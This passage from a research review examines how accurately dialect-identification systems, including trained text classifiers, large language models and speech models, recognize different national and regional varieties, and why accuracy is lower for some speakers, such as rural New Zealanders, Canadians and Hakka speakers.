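Recall was 11 percent in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, and 17 percent in neighboring Bihar. Dunn concludes that these areas probably do not have distinct, predictable varieties of English, and that their boundaries were based only on distance. If so, the South Asian score of 0.14 reflects a badly chosen label more than a failure to recognize a dialect. The simple grammar scored twice as high there, at 0.29, which suggests that the full grammar was fitting accidental details of the training samples. The tweets are also less representative of the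 whole population than those from North America or Europe, because English speakers and Twitter users in South Asia are a narrower group.

### Large language models

Large language models make different mistakes. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 of them on nine national varieties of English: American, Australian, British, Canadian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish. The models came from the Claude, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek families. Each model read a conversation between a user and an assistant and chose its dialect from the nine.

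Language models first wrote the conversations in American English, each around a word that varies between dialects. They then converted each conversation into the other eight varieties by applying rules for vocabulary, spelling and, in two of the three versions, grammar. Native speakers, many of them linguists, had rated how common each feature is on a scale of 1 to 4, and this rating set the probability of applying it (0, 30, 60 or 100 percent). One of the two versions with grammar rules included features that people use themselves, such as "youse" for "you", and the other included only those that the raters thought suitable for an AI assistant. This method keeps the topic the same across dialects, but the test measures how well models recognize these rules in generated text, which may differ from how people write.

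None of the 17 models reached 40 percent on Canadian English, although the best averaged about 70 percent. Claude Opus 4.1 had a 95 percent confidence interval of 69 to 72 percent.

| Model | Canadian conversations labeled Canadian | Canadian conversations labeled American |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31% | 27% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15% | 69% |

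These percentages combine conversations of one, two, four and eight turns, where a turn is a user message and a reply. Short conversations often fit more than one dialect, so some of the American labels may be defensible. The models also tended to label Philippine English as American, and Irish, Scottish and Indian English as British.

To allow for this overlap, Oh and colleagues accepted any label for which every dialect feature in the conversation was valid, which makes scores higher than they would be with one right answer. Random guessing scored 31 percent on one-turn conversations and 22 percent on eight-turn ones, whereas it would score 11 percent with nine options and a single correct answer. Always answering "British" averaged about 31 percent. Qwen3-8B, a small model, did little better, scoring between 31 and 34 percent overall.

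Qwen3-8B did worse on texts with more dialect grammar. On one-turn conversations, it scored 35 percent with vocabulary and spelling changes alone and 24 percent with the grammar that people use themselves. Part of this drop may come from the scoring, since a text with more features fits fewer dialects. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering did better. The strongest model tested dates from 2025, so newer models may well score higher.

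The same study also used real language from the International Corpus of English, a collection of texts and transcribed speech sorted by country. Removing passages that had obvious clues such as "Sydney", or no dialect features, left 4,761 samples from six countries. Qwen3-8B correctly labeled 62.5 percent of the American samples, 57.3 percent of the Philippine, 44.1 percent of the Indian, 31.2 percent of the Irish, 27.3 percent of the Nigerian and 11.2 percent of the Australian. The American samples were personal letters and the others were transcribed conversations, so the American lead may partly reflect the type of text.

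### Do language models and trained classifiers fail the same speakers?

Only partly. The table sets Qwen3-8B's results on real language next to the recall of Dunn's Twitter classifier for the same six countries.

| Country | Recall, trained classifier | Recall, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 98% | 57% |
| India | 97% | 44% |
| Ireland | 95% | 31% |
| Nigeria | 95% | 27% |
| United States | 89% | 63% |
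| Australia | 83% | 11% |

The United States ranks fifth of six countries with the trained classifier but first with the language model. The other five countries stay in the same order, with Australia last in both columns. Canada, which is not in the corpus comparison, did badly with both kinds of system. It had the lowest score in the trained classifier's Twitter results and scored below 40 percent with every language model.

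The systems differ more in how they handle writers outside the dominant varieties. The trained classifier mislabeled only 2 or 3 percent of samples from Indian and Philippine writers, while the language models often labeled these writers British or American. A system that overuses these two labels will have high recall for British and American speakers but lower recall for everyone else.

Two systems and six countries are limited evidence for a general rule. Qwen3-8B is a weak model, and transcribed conversation differs from a collection of tweets. However, the benchmark's larger models made similar mistakes on Canadian English and still tended to choose the American label.

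### Speech

Speech classifiers tend to confuse dialects from neighboring regions. *Voxlect* covers 11 language groups, with more than 2 million training recordings from 30 public collections. Its classifier built on Whisper-Large confused Zhongyuan and Ji-Lu Mandarin, spoken in adjoining parts of northern China, 21.3 percent of the time. It also labeled 16.2 percent of Spanish clips from Central America and the Caribbean as Andean-Pacific, a group that includes Peru. It seldom confused European with Latin American Spanish.

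The most detailed results concern India, where the labels are mostly separate languages. The classifier recognized 87 percent of Kashmiri clips and 85 percent of Dogri clips, but only 64.6 percent of Hindi and 64.1 percent of Urdu, the two lowest figures among the 23 labels. It labeled 17.1 percent of Urdu clips as Hindi and 12.5 percent of Hindi clips as Urdu. Everyday spoken Hindi and Urdu are very similar, so a short clip may contain little that distinguishes them. Both have far more speakers than Kashmiri or Dogri, so this is another case where a widely spoken variety is harder to recognize than a smaller one.

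Indian English's score of 100 percent is suspicious. Its recordings came from Common Voice, a project in which volunteers read sentences aloud, while those for the other 22 languages came from IndicVoices. The classifier could therefore have learned to recognize the recording conditions rather than the language. The same problem affects Cantonese, whose clips came from Common Voice, while the Mandarin clips came from KeSpeech.

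Overall scores give some idea of how uneven the results are in other languages. For French, Whisper-Large reached 87.0 percent accuracy but a macro-averaged F-score of only 0.71. For Mandarin and Cantonese together, the figures were 82.5 percent and 0.70. Such gaps suggest that the model recognises dialects with few test clips less accurately than common ones. Spanish had no such gap, with 77.8 percent and 0.79.

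### Arabic and Norwegian

NADI (Nuanced Arabic Dialect Identification) is a yearly competition to build the best Arabic dialect classifier. It switched from text to speech in 2025. In *ELYADATA & LIA at NADI 2025*, Elleuch, Saidi and colleagues (2025) describe that year's winning entry, which they built by retraining part of Whisper. It labeled 79.83 percent of the test recordings correctly, but this overall figure doesn't show how accurate the classifier was on each dialect.

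The next year's contest, described in *NADI 2026* (Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues, 2026), was harder. It tested entries on new recordings from 18 cities in six countries, and contestants knew only that the countries would come from a list of 20. The organizers' baseline system scored 81.19 percent on recordings like its training data but 28.70 percent on the new ones, where the best entry reached 56.15 percent. A classifier that works well for a country's speakers in one collection of recordings may therefore fail many of them in another.

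*DIALECTBENCH* (2024) tested how well mBERT, a language model that Google trained on text in about a hundred languages, identifies dialects in written text. Among Arabic cities, its F-scores were 0.60 for Aleppo, 0.64 for Sana'a, 0.67 for Algiers and 0.72 for Alexandria. Among four Swiss German cities, they ranged from 0.72 for Bern to 0.77 for Zurich. Another language model, XLM-R, also scored lowest on Bern and highest on Zurich, but its scores were lower, at 0.56 and 0.68. mBERT scored much higher on British and North American English than on these cities, at 0.90 and 0.88.

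Tests of Norwegian dialect classifiers can leave out a whole dialect group. In the NorSID contest at the 2025 VarDial workshop, entrants had to identify the dialect of short requests to a digital assistant. Translators wrote the same requests in different dialects, so topic gave no clue. According to *Add Noise, Tasks, or Layers?* (2025), the data cover only three of Norway's four major dialect groups, along with standard written Bokmål. A classifier trained on these data has no label for the fourth group, so it misidentifies all of that group's speakers, and the test does not count those errors.

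The dialects also have unequal numbers of test sentences. *HiTZ at VarDial 2025 NorSID* (2024) reports 1,000 for North Norwegian, 18 percent of the total. A classifier could therefore misclassify all of them and still reach 82 percent accuracy.

### Why scores from different tests cannot share one ranking

The classifiers saw very different amounts of text, so Canada's results of 0.81 on Twitter, 0.98 on longer samples and 33 percent from Claude Opus 4.1 do not show that one system recognises Canadians better than another.

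A simple model shows how much length matters. Suppose a classifier separates two varieties by adding up a little evidence from each word, and that the words are independent. If a sample becomes *k* times as long, the distance between the two varieties' average totals grows by a factor of *k*, but the random spread around each average grows only by √*k*. The separation relative to the spread therefore grows by √*k*, and

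accuracy = Φ(√*k* × *d* / 2)

where *d* is the separation at the original length, in standard deviations, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z*. If *d* is 2 for samples of 1,000 words, accuracy is Φ(1), or 84 percent. At 3,910 words, √*k* is 1.98 and accuracy rises to about 98 percent. For a single tweet of 17 words, √*k* is 0.13 and accuracy is about 55 percent, hardly better than a coin toss. The difference between the two varieties is the same in all three cases.

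Words in real speech are not independent, so the gains from longer clips are usually smaller, and they vary between languages. In *Voxlect*, the macro-averaged F-score for the languages of India rose from 0.66 on clips of up to 6 seconds to 0.97 on longer ones. For Tibetan it rose from 0.70 to 0.83. Mandarin stayed at 0.70 and Spanish at 0.78, which suggests that more speech from the same people would not have improved dialect classification in those two languages.

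Scores also depend on the number of possible answers. Oh and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the same real-language samples twice, first with nine options and then with only the six countries present in the samples. Its average score rose from 38.9 to 47.4 percent, and its score for Irish English rose from 31.2 to 48.2 percent. Its score for Australian English barely changed, from 11.2 to 12.7 percent.

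## How uneven is accuracy inside one country, and do rural speakers fare worse?

A classifier's recall for New Zealand combines writers in Auckland with those in small farming towns, so the national figure can be reasonable even if the classifier is nearly always wrong in some places. Dunn and Wong looked for such places by scoring English classifiers separately in 1,120 cities. Accuracy varied widely inside all 12 countries they studied, and on their map of New Zealand it was lower in rural areas. The evidence that accuracy varies within countries is much stronger than the evidence that it is lower in rural areas.

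### Accuracy in 1,120 cities

The study covers two countries from each of six regions, with 69 to 100 cities per country. Each "city" includes everything within 50 kilometers of its center. Dunn and Wong combined tweets from the same place and time until each sample had 500 words, half the length Dunn had used before. Shorter samples lower accuracy, but there are more of them per city, which makes it easier to see where errors occur.

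Dunn and Wong trained their classifier on the late-2018 tweets described earlier, using counts of 6,119 constructions, and tested it monthly from 2019 to 2021 without retraining. One version chose among the six inner-circle countries, another among the six outer-circle countries, and a third among all 12. Inner-circle countries supplied about three times as many words as outer-circle countries (24.4 million a month against 8.4 million), and the separate versions keep this extra data from distorting the comparison.

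In the table, a city's accuracy is the share of its samples that the classifier assigned to the right country, averaged over the test period. Moran's I is higher when neighboring cities have similar accuracy.

| Country | Cities | Average accuracy | Lowest city | Highest city | Moran's I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 98 | 61% | 18% | 83% | 0.30 |
| Canada | 95 | 65% | 7% | 100% | 0.54 |
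| Ireland | 100 | 58% | 35% | 89% | 0.17 |
| New Zealand | 99 | 36% | 8% | 62% | 0.20 |
| United Kingdom | 89 | 73% | 41% | 82% | 0.22 |
| United States | 86 | 79% | 53% | 97% | 0.18 |
| Ghana | 69 | 86% | 42% | 94% | 0.30 |
| India | 96 | 84% | 27% | 95% | 0.38 |
| Kenya | 98 | 89% | 62% | 97% | 0.24 |
| Malaysia | 99 | 79% | 50% | 95% | 0.70 |
| Pakistan | 100 | 70% | 15% | 87% | 0.42 |
| Philippines | 91 | 77% | 37% | 88% | – |

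Average accuracy by country ranged from 36 percent in New Zealand to 89 percent in Kenya, and the worst Kenyan city scored as high as the best New Zealand one. In six countries, the gap between the best and worst cities was larger than the 53-point gap between those two national averages.

More data did not bring higher accuracy. Ghana supplied 1.1 million words a month, about half as many as New Zealand, but its cities averaged 50 points higher. Dunn and Wong think outer-circle varieties such as Ghana's are easier to tell apart partly because they are spoken alongside more languages.

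Chance widens the range between the best and worst city, but the noise is probably small for most cities. Canada's 4.9 million words a month make about 9,800 samples, or roughly 100 per city, and three years of testing would bring that to 3,700 per city. With that many independent samples, the standard error of a city's accuracy is less than one point. But Dunn and Wong kept each city's natural share of the data, so small towns had far fewer samples. A town with one sample a month would have 36 in total and a standard error of about 8 points.

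Even that is too little to turn a true accuracy of 65 percent into 7 percent, Canada's lowest figure. A more likely problem is that a few people may have written most of a small town's tweets, in which case the figure describes them and not the town. The classifier probably labeled most of their samples as American English. In the first test month, the 12-country version confused Canadian with American English 1,488 times and Canadian with Indian English 48 times.

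Dunn and Wong found a significant geographic pattern in every country. They adjusted Moran's I for the different numbers of samples per city, so that places with little data would not count as outliers. Malaysia's Moran's I of 0.70 means that its well-recognized cities tend to lie near each other, as do its badly recognized ones. The pattern is much weaker in Ireland, at 0.17, but accuracy still ranged from 35 to 89 percent across Irish cities.

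The 50-kilometer circles make these figures harder to interpret. Each circle covers about 7,850 square kilometers, so a hundred of them have a combined area more than ten times that of Ireland. Unless each tweet was assigned to only one city, neighboring cities shared some of their data, which would raise Moran's I.

### Accuracy over three years

The classifiers became less accurate as the tweets moved further from their 2018 training data.

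| Version | F-score, January 2019 | F-score, December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Six inner-circle countries | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Six outer-circle countries | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| All 12 countries | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Accuracy fell at about the same rate in most countries. Dunn and Wong take this as a sign that the model was becoming outdated, since a change in one country's English should make accuracy fall faster in that country alone.

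New Zealand was the only exception. Its recall fell faster than that of the other inner-circle countries, but its precision did not. If Australians or Britons had started to write more like New Zealanders, the classifier would have labelled more of their samples as New Zealand, and precision would have dropped. Dunn and Wong therefore conclude that New Zealand's tweets had become more like those from other countries. A separate error analysis supports this, since the classifier increasingly mistook New Zealand samples for Australian and British ones.

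This decline could reflect a change in who was tweeting rather than a change in New Zealanders' grammar. Fixing each city's share of the samples rules out a shift from Auckland to Wellington, for example, but not different people tweeting within Auckland. Either way, a classifier trained in 2018 missed a growing share of New Zealand samples. The 36 percent in the city table is an average over all three years, so accuracy was probably lower by the end.

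### Cities and provinces in China and Vietnam

Recent speech studies that label regional dialects rather than countries also show large gaps within one country. Liao, Mu and colleagues (2026) describe a contest to identify 16 varieties spoken in China in *Summary of the ChinaVoices Challenge 2026*. Some labels are cities, such as Wuhan and Nanjing, some are provinces, and others are groups such as Hakka and Cantonese that many linguists consider separate languages. The organizers supplied about three hours of labeled speech per variety and tested entries on about seven hours per variety from other speakers.

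The table shows the accuracy of the three best entries for half of the varieties.

| Variety | Average of the top three | Lowest of the three | Highest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern Mandarin | 99.5% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| Cantonese | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100.0% |
| Shaanxi | 95.6% | 92.5% | 98.2% |
| Changsha | 74.7% | 70.6% | 79.1% |
| Minnan | 68.1% | 40.3% | 84.9% |
| Nanjing | 67.1% | 44.4% | 86.2% |
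| Shanxi | 66.0% | 49.3% | 77.3% |
| Hakka | 43.3% | 23.6% | 61.9% |

Unequal training data might explain part of these gaps. Contestants could add public recordings to the organizers' three hours, and more public recordings exist for some varieties, such as Cantonese and Sichuanese, than for others. A shortage of test data does not explain the gaps, because every variety had about the same amount.

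The top two systems differed far more in accuracy for Hakka speakers than in overall accuracy. The winning entry averaged 83.2 percent over the 16 varieties and the runner-up 78.5 percent, but on Hakka the winner scored 61.9 percent and the runner-up 23.6 percent. The runner-up was better on 9 of the 16 varieties, including Minnan and Shandong.

When the systems confused two dialects, the errors often ran mostly in one direction. The top three entries labeled 18.6 percent of Changsha recordings as Wuhan, but only 6.3 percent of Wuhan recordings as Changsha. They labeled 14.9 percent of Nanjing recordings as Anhui, and 5.3 percent of Anhui recordings as Nanjing. If similarity between dialects were the only cause, the two rates in each pair should be closer. Liao and colleagues suggest that variation within a dialect, the coverage of the samples and the boundaries the systems learned may also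 play a part.

A second Chinese test, with ten labels, gives a different ranking. *Speech-Driven End-to-End Language Discrimination towards Chinese Dialects* (2026) reports accuracy of 100 percent for Nanchang and 99 percent for Changsha. The top three entries in the ChinaVoices contest averaged 67.9 percent for Nanchang and 74.7 percent for Changsha. The contest's extra labels probably account for some of the difference, since most of its misclassified Changsha speech was labeled Wuhan, which was not among the ten. Accuracy for Hakka was low in both tests, and in the ten-label test it was 41.2 percent, the same as for the Hebei dialect.

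Finer labels also lower the scores in Vietnam. The speech model in *ViP-VL* (2026) reached an F-score of 93.2 percent when choosing among three regions (north, center and south) and 57.2 percent when choosing among 63 provinces. Random guessing among 63 provinces would be right less than 2 percent of the time, so the model picks up local differences. But province borders may not follow differences in speech, and a single average doesn't show whose speech the model gets wrong.

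### What the rural finding rests on

None of these Chinese and Vietnamese figures separates rural from urban speakers. The claim that dialect classifiers do worse on rural speakers comes mainly from Dunn and Wong's map of New Zealand, which they examined closely because it had the lowest accuracy and the clearest change over time. The classifier was most consistent in Auckland, Wellington and Christchurch, and much less accurate in Northland and Southland, where the local language is known to be distinctive. Dunn and Wong also report that accuracy was consistently lower in more rural areas around the country.

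They did not classify the 99 collection points as rural or urban, give an average for each group, or test the difference. They also did not describe a rural gap in any of the other 11 countries. The map is therefore an exploratory result.

New Zealand's Moran's I, 0.20, is also among the lowest in the study. This is consistent with a rural gap, because low accuracy in the countryside around cities with high accuracy would lower the statistic.

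The average of 36 percent is similarly ambiguous because it counts a small town as much as Auckland. If large cities supply more samples and the classifier does better there, it labels more than 36 percent of all New Zealand samples correctly, and the average is low partly because rural places get equal weight.

The map can't show how accurate the classifier is for people on remote farms either. A farmer 40 kilometers from Christchurch counts as part of Christchurch, and anyone more than 50 kilometers from every collection point is missing. Dunn's later study of 16 countries used tweets gathered within 25 kilometers of airports, so its sample is probably even more urban.

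### Fewer posts from rural places

Even datasets that include rural places contain less data from them. *A Tale of Cities* (Hecht and Stephens, 2014) analyzed 56.7 million tweets tagged with the coordinates they were sent from, by 1.6 million users in the United States. The most urban class of counties had 3.5 times as many Twitter users per resident as the most rural class, and 5.3 times as many tweets per resident. For Foursquare, a location-sharing app, the ratio of users was 24.4.

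Hecht and Stephens also had to decide who was local. In their example, a tourist from San Francisco spends five days tweeting from Yosemite National Park, and counting those tweets by location would credit them to one of the rural counties around the park. The ratio of 3.5 came from assigning each user to the county where they were most active. When the researchers instead counted users as local to a county only if they had posted tweets there at least ten days apart, the ratio fell to 2.7.

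Dunn and Wong collected tweets by location, so visitors could also affect their results. If the classifier labels an Australian tourist's tweets from Northland as Australian, it has identified the dialect correctly, but the result is scored as an error. Pooling tweets helps less with this problem in a small place with many tourists, where visitors may write much of the sample. Some of the low rural accuracy in New Zealand could therefore come from visitors' tweets.

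People who geotag their tweets differ from the general population in more than where they live. In *Population Bias in Geotagged Tweets*, Malik, Lamba and colleagues (2015) matched 2.6 million of these users in the US to census areas of roughly equal population. Urban areas had more of them than expected for their population, even after controlling for other characteristics. So did areas that were richer, younger, on a coast or further east, and those with large Asian, Black or Hispanic populations. A rural gap in accuracy may therefore also reflect differences in age or income.

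The skew exists even within metropolitan areas. Pavalanathan and Eisenstein (2015), in *Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data*, compared each county's share of tweets with its share of residents within each of the ten largest US metropolitan areas. In New York, about 14 percent of the tweets would have to move to another county for the shares to match, while in Los Angeles the figure is about 1 percent. Manhattan had too many tweets for its population and Brooklyn too few, perhaps because people tweet from work or on a night out.

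To correct this imbalance, Pavalanathan and Eisenstein resampled the tweets in a pilot study to match county populations, and found that the words typical of each metropolitan area changed little. But even the outlying counties of a metropolitan area are near a big city, so adding data from remote places might make more of a difference.

### A controlled test on location

In *The Effect of Population and “Structural” Biases on Social Media-based Algorithms*, a controlled study of geolocation in the United States, Johnson, McMahon and colleagues (2017) changed the share of rural text in the training data to see whether rural accuracy improved. They used two published algorithms, one based on text and one on social connections, and sorted results with a government scale that ranks counties from 1 (most urban) to 6 (most rural). "Urban" here means classes 1 and 2, and "rural" means classes 5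 and 6.

The text algorithm learns where each word tends to occur, along with each time zone, language setting and location entry in users' profiles, and represents each as a probability map with one or more peaks. To place a new tweet, it combines the maps for the tweet's words and profile entries and picks the most probable point. Johnson and colleagues trained each model on 30,000 tweets from October 2014 and tested it on later tweets by other users. The table shows the share of tweets that the algorithm placed within 100 kilometers of their origin.

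| Training tweets | Rural share of training data | Urban tweets placed correctly | Rural tweets placed correctly | All tweets placed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 9.0% | 23.0% | 9.9% | 20.6% |
| Matched to the population | 15.0% | 22.1% | 10.5% | 20.4% |
| Urban only | 0% | 27.6% | 4.9% | 19.5% |
| Rural only | 100% | 5.0% | 17.9% | 6.8% |

With ordinary training data, the model was 2.3 times as likely to place an urban tweet correctly as a rural one. Matching the training data to the population raised rural accuracy by 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error. Training on rural tweets alone raised it to 17.9 percent, still below the ordinary model's accuracy on urban tweets. Doubling the number of training tweets did not change this, nor did replacing the 100-kilometer limit with others between 20 and 500 kilometers.

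In a fair comparison, where each group has a model trained only on its own tweets, the gap is 9.7 points (27.6 against 17.9), compared with 13.1 points for the ordinary model. Johnson and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to structural bias, a disadvantage that comes from the design of the algorithm. But their experiment can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the tweets. If rural tweets contain fewer clues to location, any text algorithm would do worse on them.

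The network algorithm locates users by their connections, not by what they write. It links two users if each has mentioned the other, and estimates an unknown user's home as the median location of the linked users whose homes are known. It repeats this five times, so that locations spread through the network. Many users have no usable links, so the algorithm can place only a small share of all users.

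| Training users | Urban users it could place | Of those, within 100 km | Rural users it could place | Of those, within 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 13.1% | 25.7% | 8.1% | 20.6% |
| Matched to the population | 12.4% | 20.6% | 9.5% | 39.2% |
| Rural only | 4.6% | 1.0% | 8.4% | 59.2% |

Multiplying the two columns gives the share of all users that the algorithm placed correctly. With the random sample, this is 3.4 percent of urban users and 1.7 percent of rural ones. With matched data, it is 2.6 percent of urban users and 3.7 percent of rural ones, so the rural disadvantage reverses. The rural-only version had just 6,000 training examples because there were too few rural users for more.

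The algorithms respond so differently because rural users mostly talk to other rural users. Johnson and colleagues found that 90 percent of links between users of known location joined people from the same class of county. Adding rural users therefore gives other rural users more neighbors with known locations and has little effect on users elsewhere. The text model still associates words used nationwide with cities, where most of the people who use them live.

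### How overall accuracy hides rural losses

The text model reached its highest overall accuracy when Johnson and colleagues replaced a quarter of the rural training tweets with urban ones. Overall accuracy rose from 20.6 to 21.0 percent, while rural accuracy fell from 9.9 to 6.8 percent.

The 0.4-point rise is well inside the ordinary model's margin of error of 1.9 points either way, so this version may not be the best. The 3.1-point rural loss is much larger than the 0.4-point margin on the rural figure. Someone choosing between the two versions by overall accuracy would have no reason to avoid the one that is a third worse for rural users.

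This follows from how the average is calculated. About 64 percent of the tweets are urban and 9 percent are rural, so

effect on overall accuracy = 0.64 × (urban change) + 0.09 × (rural change) + 0.27 × (change in the counties between)

An urban gain of 0.5 points adds 0.32 points to overall accuracy, while a rural loss of 3.1 points, six times as large, subtracts only 0.28. If the test tweets followed the census, with 55 percent urban and 15 percent rural, the urban gain would add 0.28 points and the rural loss would subtract 0.47. A developer who tests on an unadjusted Twitter sample therefore gives rural errors less than two-thirds of the weight they would have if the sample matched the population.

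Rural gaps also appear in newer systems that work from pictures. *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025) tested ten models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, on 1,080 street photographs from South Korea. Together they placed 37.4 percent of urban scenes but only 13.6 percent of rural ones within 20 kilometers, and many of the wrong answers were Seoul. The test did not measure how residents speak, but it shows that a rural gap can persist in much more capable models.

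More rural training data does not always remove the gap. *Employing self-supervised learning models for cross-linguistic child speech maturity classification* (2025) describes a program that judges how mature a young child's vocal sounds are. Its recall averaged 70.7 percent on urban recordings and 67.8 percent on rural ones, although 79 percent of its training clips were rural. Wind and overlapping voices in the rural recordings may explain the difference.

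### Does a result about location apply to dialect?

The effect of averaging does apply to dialect classifiers. If a developer scores one on unadjusted tweets, serving rural speakers better will raise its overall accuracy only slightly, because few of the test samples come from them. Both kinds of system are also short of rural training data, since they often learn from geotagged tweets.

The size of the rural gap in the text algorithm's accuracy does not carry over to a grammar-based classifier. Johnson and colleagues found that the most urban tweets had 25 percent more words tied to a particular place than the most rural ones, which makes urban tweets easier for the text algorithm to locate. Dunn and Wong's features leave such words out, so their classifier cannot favor cities for that reason.

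Johnson and colleagues also suspect that the fixed distances used in many text algorithms reduce accuracy for rural speakers. A school mascot's name, for example, points to a small area in a city but a much larger one in the countryside, where school districts cover more ground. An algorithm that uses the same distance for both will use rural words less well. A classifier that only chooses between countries has no such distance setting.

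A group whose language is strongly regional can still be hard to locate. Pavalanathan and Eisenstein found that people under 30 used more of the non-standard words typical of their city than older people did. Yet the geolocation model was more accurate for older users, who mentioned more local names, such as sports teams. It was also more accurate for men than for women.

Rural speakers might be easier to classify than urban speakers in some countries, if they keep regional forms that city people have dropped and the training data contain enough of those forms. If most of the training data come from cities, the classifier may give these forms little weight or associate them with the wrong country. New Zealand's map fits the second possibility, but sparse data or tweets by tourists could also explain it. One could test this directly by sorting all 1,120 of Dunn and Wong's collection points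 by population density, leaving out tweets by visitors, and comparing rural and urban accuracy in each country using equal numbers of writers.

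## Why do classifiers fail more often for some speakers?

Low accuracy has other possible causes besides those suggested for rural New Zealand. A variety may be very similar to a neighboring one, or its samples may be labeled wrongly or too narrowly. The classifier may rely on topics and names instead of language, or the program that turns text into numbers may handle the variety badly. These causes overlap, so several can contribute to one low score.

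### Closeness to a neighboring variety

Varieties whose speakers stay in contact share most of their words and grammar, so many samples contain little that distinguishes them. The 16 countries in *Syntactic Variation Across the Grammar* form 120 possible pairs, but with the full grammar, mixing up Australia and New Zealand accounted for almost a fifth of all errors. Ireland and the United Kingdom, and India and Pakistan, each accounted for another 12 percent.

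Dunn also sorted the same samples into seven world regions instead of 16 countries. With the simple grammar, the average F-score rose from 0.83 to 0.93. New Zealand had scored 0.61 and Australia 0.82, but Oceania, which combines them, scored 0.88. Some of the gain comes from having fewer labels, but the gain also shows that many of the mistakes had been between countries in the same region.

The similarity between two varieties depends on which features the classifier counts. Confusions between Canada and the United States made up 4 percent of errors with the full grammar but 12 percent with the simple grammar, more than any other pair. One classifier may therefore identify a Canadian writer's dialect correctly while another trained on the same tweets gets it wrong.

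The full-grammar classifier mislabeled Canadian samples as American far more often than the reverse. Similarity alone doesn't explain this, because it should produce errors in both directions. Dunn interprets such one-way errors as a sign that one variety is dominant, and suggests that varieties with low scores are less distinct because others influence them more. If Canadians adopt American forms more often than Americans adopt Canadian ones, some Canadian samples will look fully American, while almost no American samples will look Canadian. Unequal training data can produce the same pattern.

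### Too little data, and a preference for common labels

A classifier that sees few samples of a variety may mistake the habits of a few writers for features of the dialect. It then does well on its training samples and badly on new ones. This probably contributed to the low scores for Zimbabwe and Indonesia.

Unequal data also changes which answer is the best guess. If training data contain 800 samples from variety A and 50 from variety C, then for any new sample

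odds of A against C = (how much likelier its features are in A than in C) × (800 / 50)

A program that minimizes its total errors should therefore answer C only when the sample's features are more than 16 times as likely in C as in A. In a linear classifier, training can set this threshold through the constant *b*ᵥ, which raises or lowers a variety's score on every sample.

The effect is much stronger for close varieties. In the simple model used earlier, two varieties differ by *d* standard deviations, and with equal numbers of samples, recall is Φ(*d*/2) for both. With 16 times as many samples of A as of C, the program that makes the fewest errors has a recall of Φ(*d*/2 + ln 16/*d*) for A and Φ(*d*/2 − ln 16/*d*) for C.

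| Distance *d* | Recall of A and C, equal data | Recall of A, 16 to 1 | Recall of C, 16 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93% | 99% | 72% |
| 2 | 84% | 99% | 35% |
| 1 | 69% | almost 100% | 1% |

At a distance of 2, overall accuracy on 800 A samples and 50 C samples rises from 84 to 95 percent, but recall for C falls from 84 to 35 percent.

Large language models also fall back on common labels. Oh and colleagues found that small models did worse on long conversations than on short ones, although longer ones contain more evidence. Short conversations often fit several dialects, so a model that defaults to American or British is often right by luck. Eight-turn conversations almost always have only one correct answer, so the same default is wrong more often. On the version of the test with the grammar that people use themselves, every model with fewer than 8 billion parameters scored below a program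 that always answers "British".

The models also rely on larger varieties for their knowledge of smaller ones. When Oh and colleagues had models rewrite American conversations in other varieties, the models used "aubergine" in Australian English, though Australians say "eggplant", and British spelling in Philippine English, which follows American spelling.

Pretraining data may also affect how well speech models classify dialects. In *Voxlect*, WavLM, pretrained only on English audio, reached a macro-averaged F-score of 0.68 on Arabic dialects, while Whisper-Large, pretrained on many languages, reached 0.92. The gap was much smaller for Mandarin and Cantonese, where the scores were 0.66 and 0.70. The two models also differ in size and design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data.

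A classifier trained on the same amount of data from every country can still be much less accurate for some countries than for others. Keleg and Magdy (2023), in *Arabic Dialect Identification under Scrutiny*, trained MarBERT, a language model for Arabic, on 18,000 tweets split equally among 18 countries. They tested it on 3,303 tweets from a separate collection, whose country labels native speakers had checked. Recall was 85 percent for Egypt, 31 percent for Syria and 25 percent for Yemen. It was between 29 and 53 percent for Saudi Arabia and its five smaller Gulf neighbors, which have similar dialects. MarBERT's earlier training data may have contained more Egyptian than Yemeni Arabic.

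### Labels that do not match the speaker

Labels based on place are wrong for many migrants. Keleg and Magdy give the example of an Egyptian living in Kuwait, whose tweets are labeled Kuwaiti. The NADI datasets, from the yearly Arabic contest described earlier, reduce this problem by including only tweets from users who had stayed in the same place for ten months, which excludes tourists but not migrants. If 15 percent of the samples from a place come from people who grew up elsewhere, a classifier that identifies every dialect perfectly will score only 85 percent there.

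Human labels can also be biased. Keleg and Magdy cite studies in which annotators, asked to choose one dialect for each sentence, chose their own too often. A dataset with many Egyptian annotators would then contain too many sentences labeled Egyptian.

Builders also choose the boundaries between dialect labels. *Voxlect* left Colombian speakers out of one of its two Spanish collections because Caribbean and Andean-Pacific Spanish overlap in Colombia. This keeps samples with doubtful labels out of the scores, but the scores then show less about how well the classifier works for Colombians.

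### Sentences that fit several dialects

A sentence can belong to several dialects, so a correct label can be incomplete. In a corpus of travel phrases that translators wrote in many Arabic dialects, the translation of "Where is the station?" is identical for 12 countries. Without hearing an accent, no one can tell which of the 12 the speaker comes from, but a test with one label per sentence counts the other 11 as wrong.

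Suppose 40 percent of the sentences from variety C are equally good in variety A. A classifier that answers "A" whenever both fit, and labels all other sentences correctly, has a recall of 60 percent for C and 100 percent for A, although a speaker of A would accept every sentence it labels "A". A classifier that chose at random between A and C for the shared sentences would have a recall of about 80 percent for C, and the same for A if 40 percent of A's sentences were also ambiguous. On equal numbers of A and C sentences, both classifiers would average about 80 percent, but the first would make all its errors on sentences from speakers of C.

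Keleg and Magdy give a general formula for the highest accuracy to expect from a classifier that picks at random among the dialects that fit:

maximum accuracy = *P*₁ + *P*₂/2 + *P*₃/3 + …

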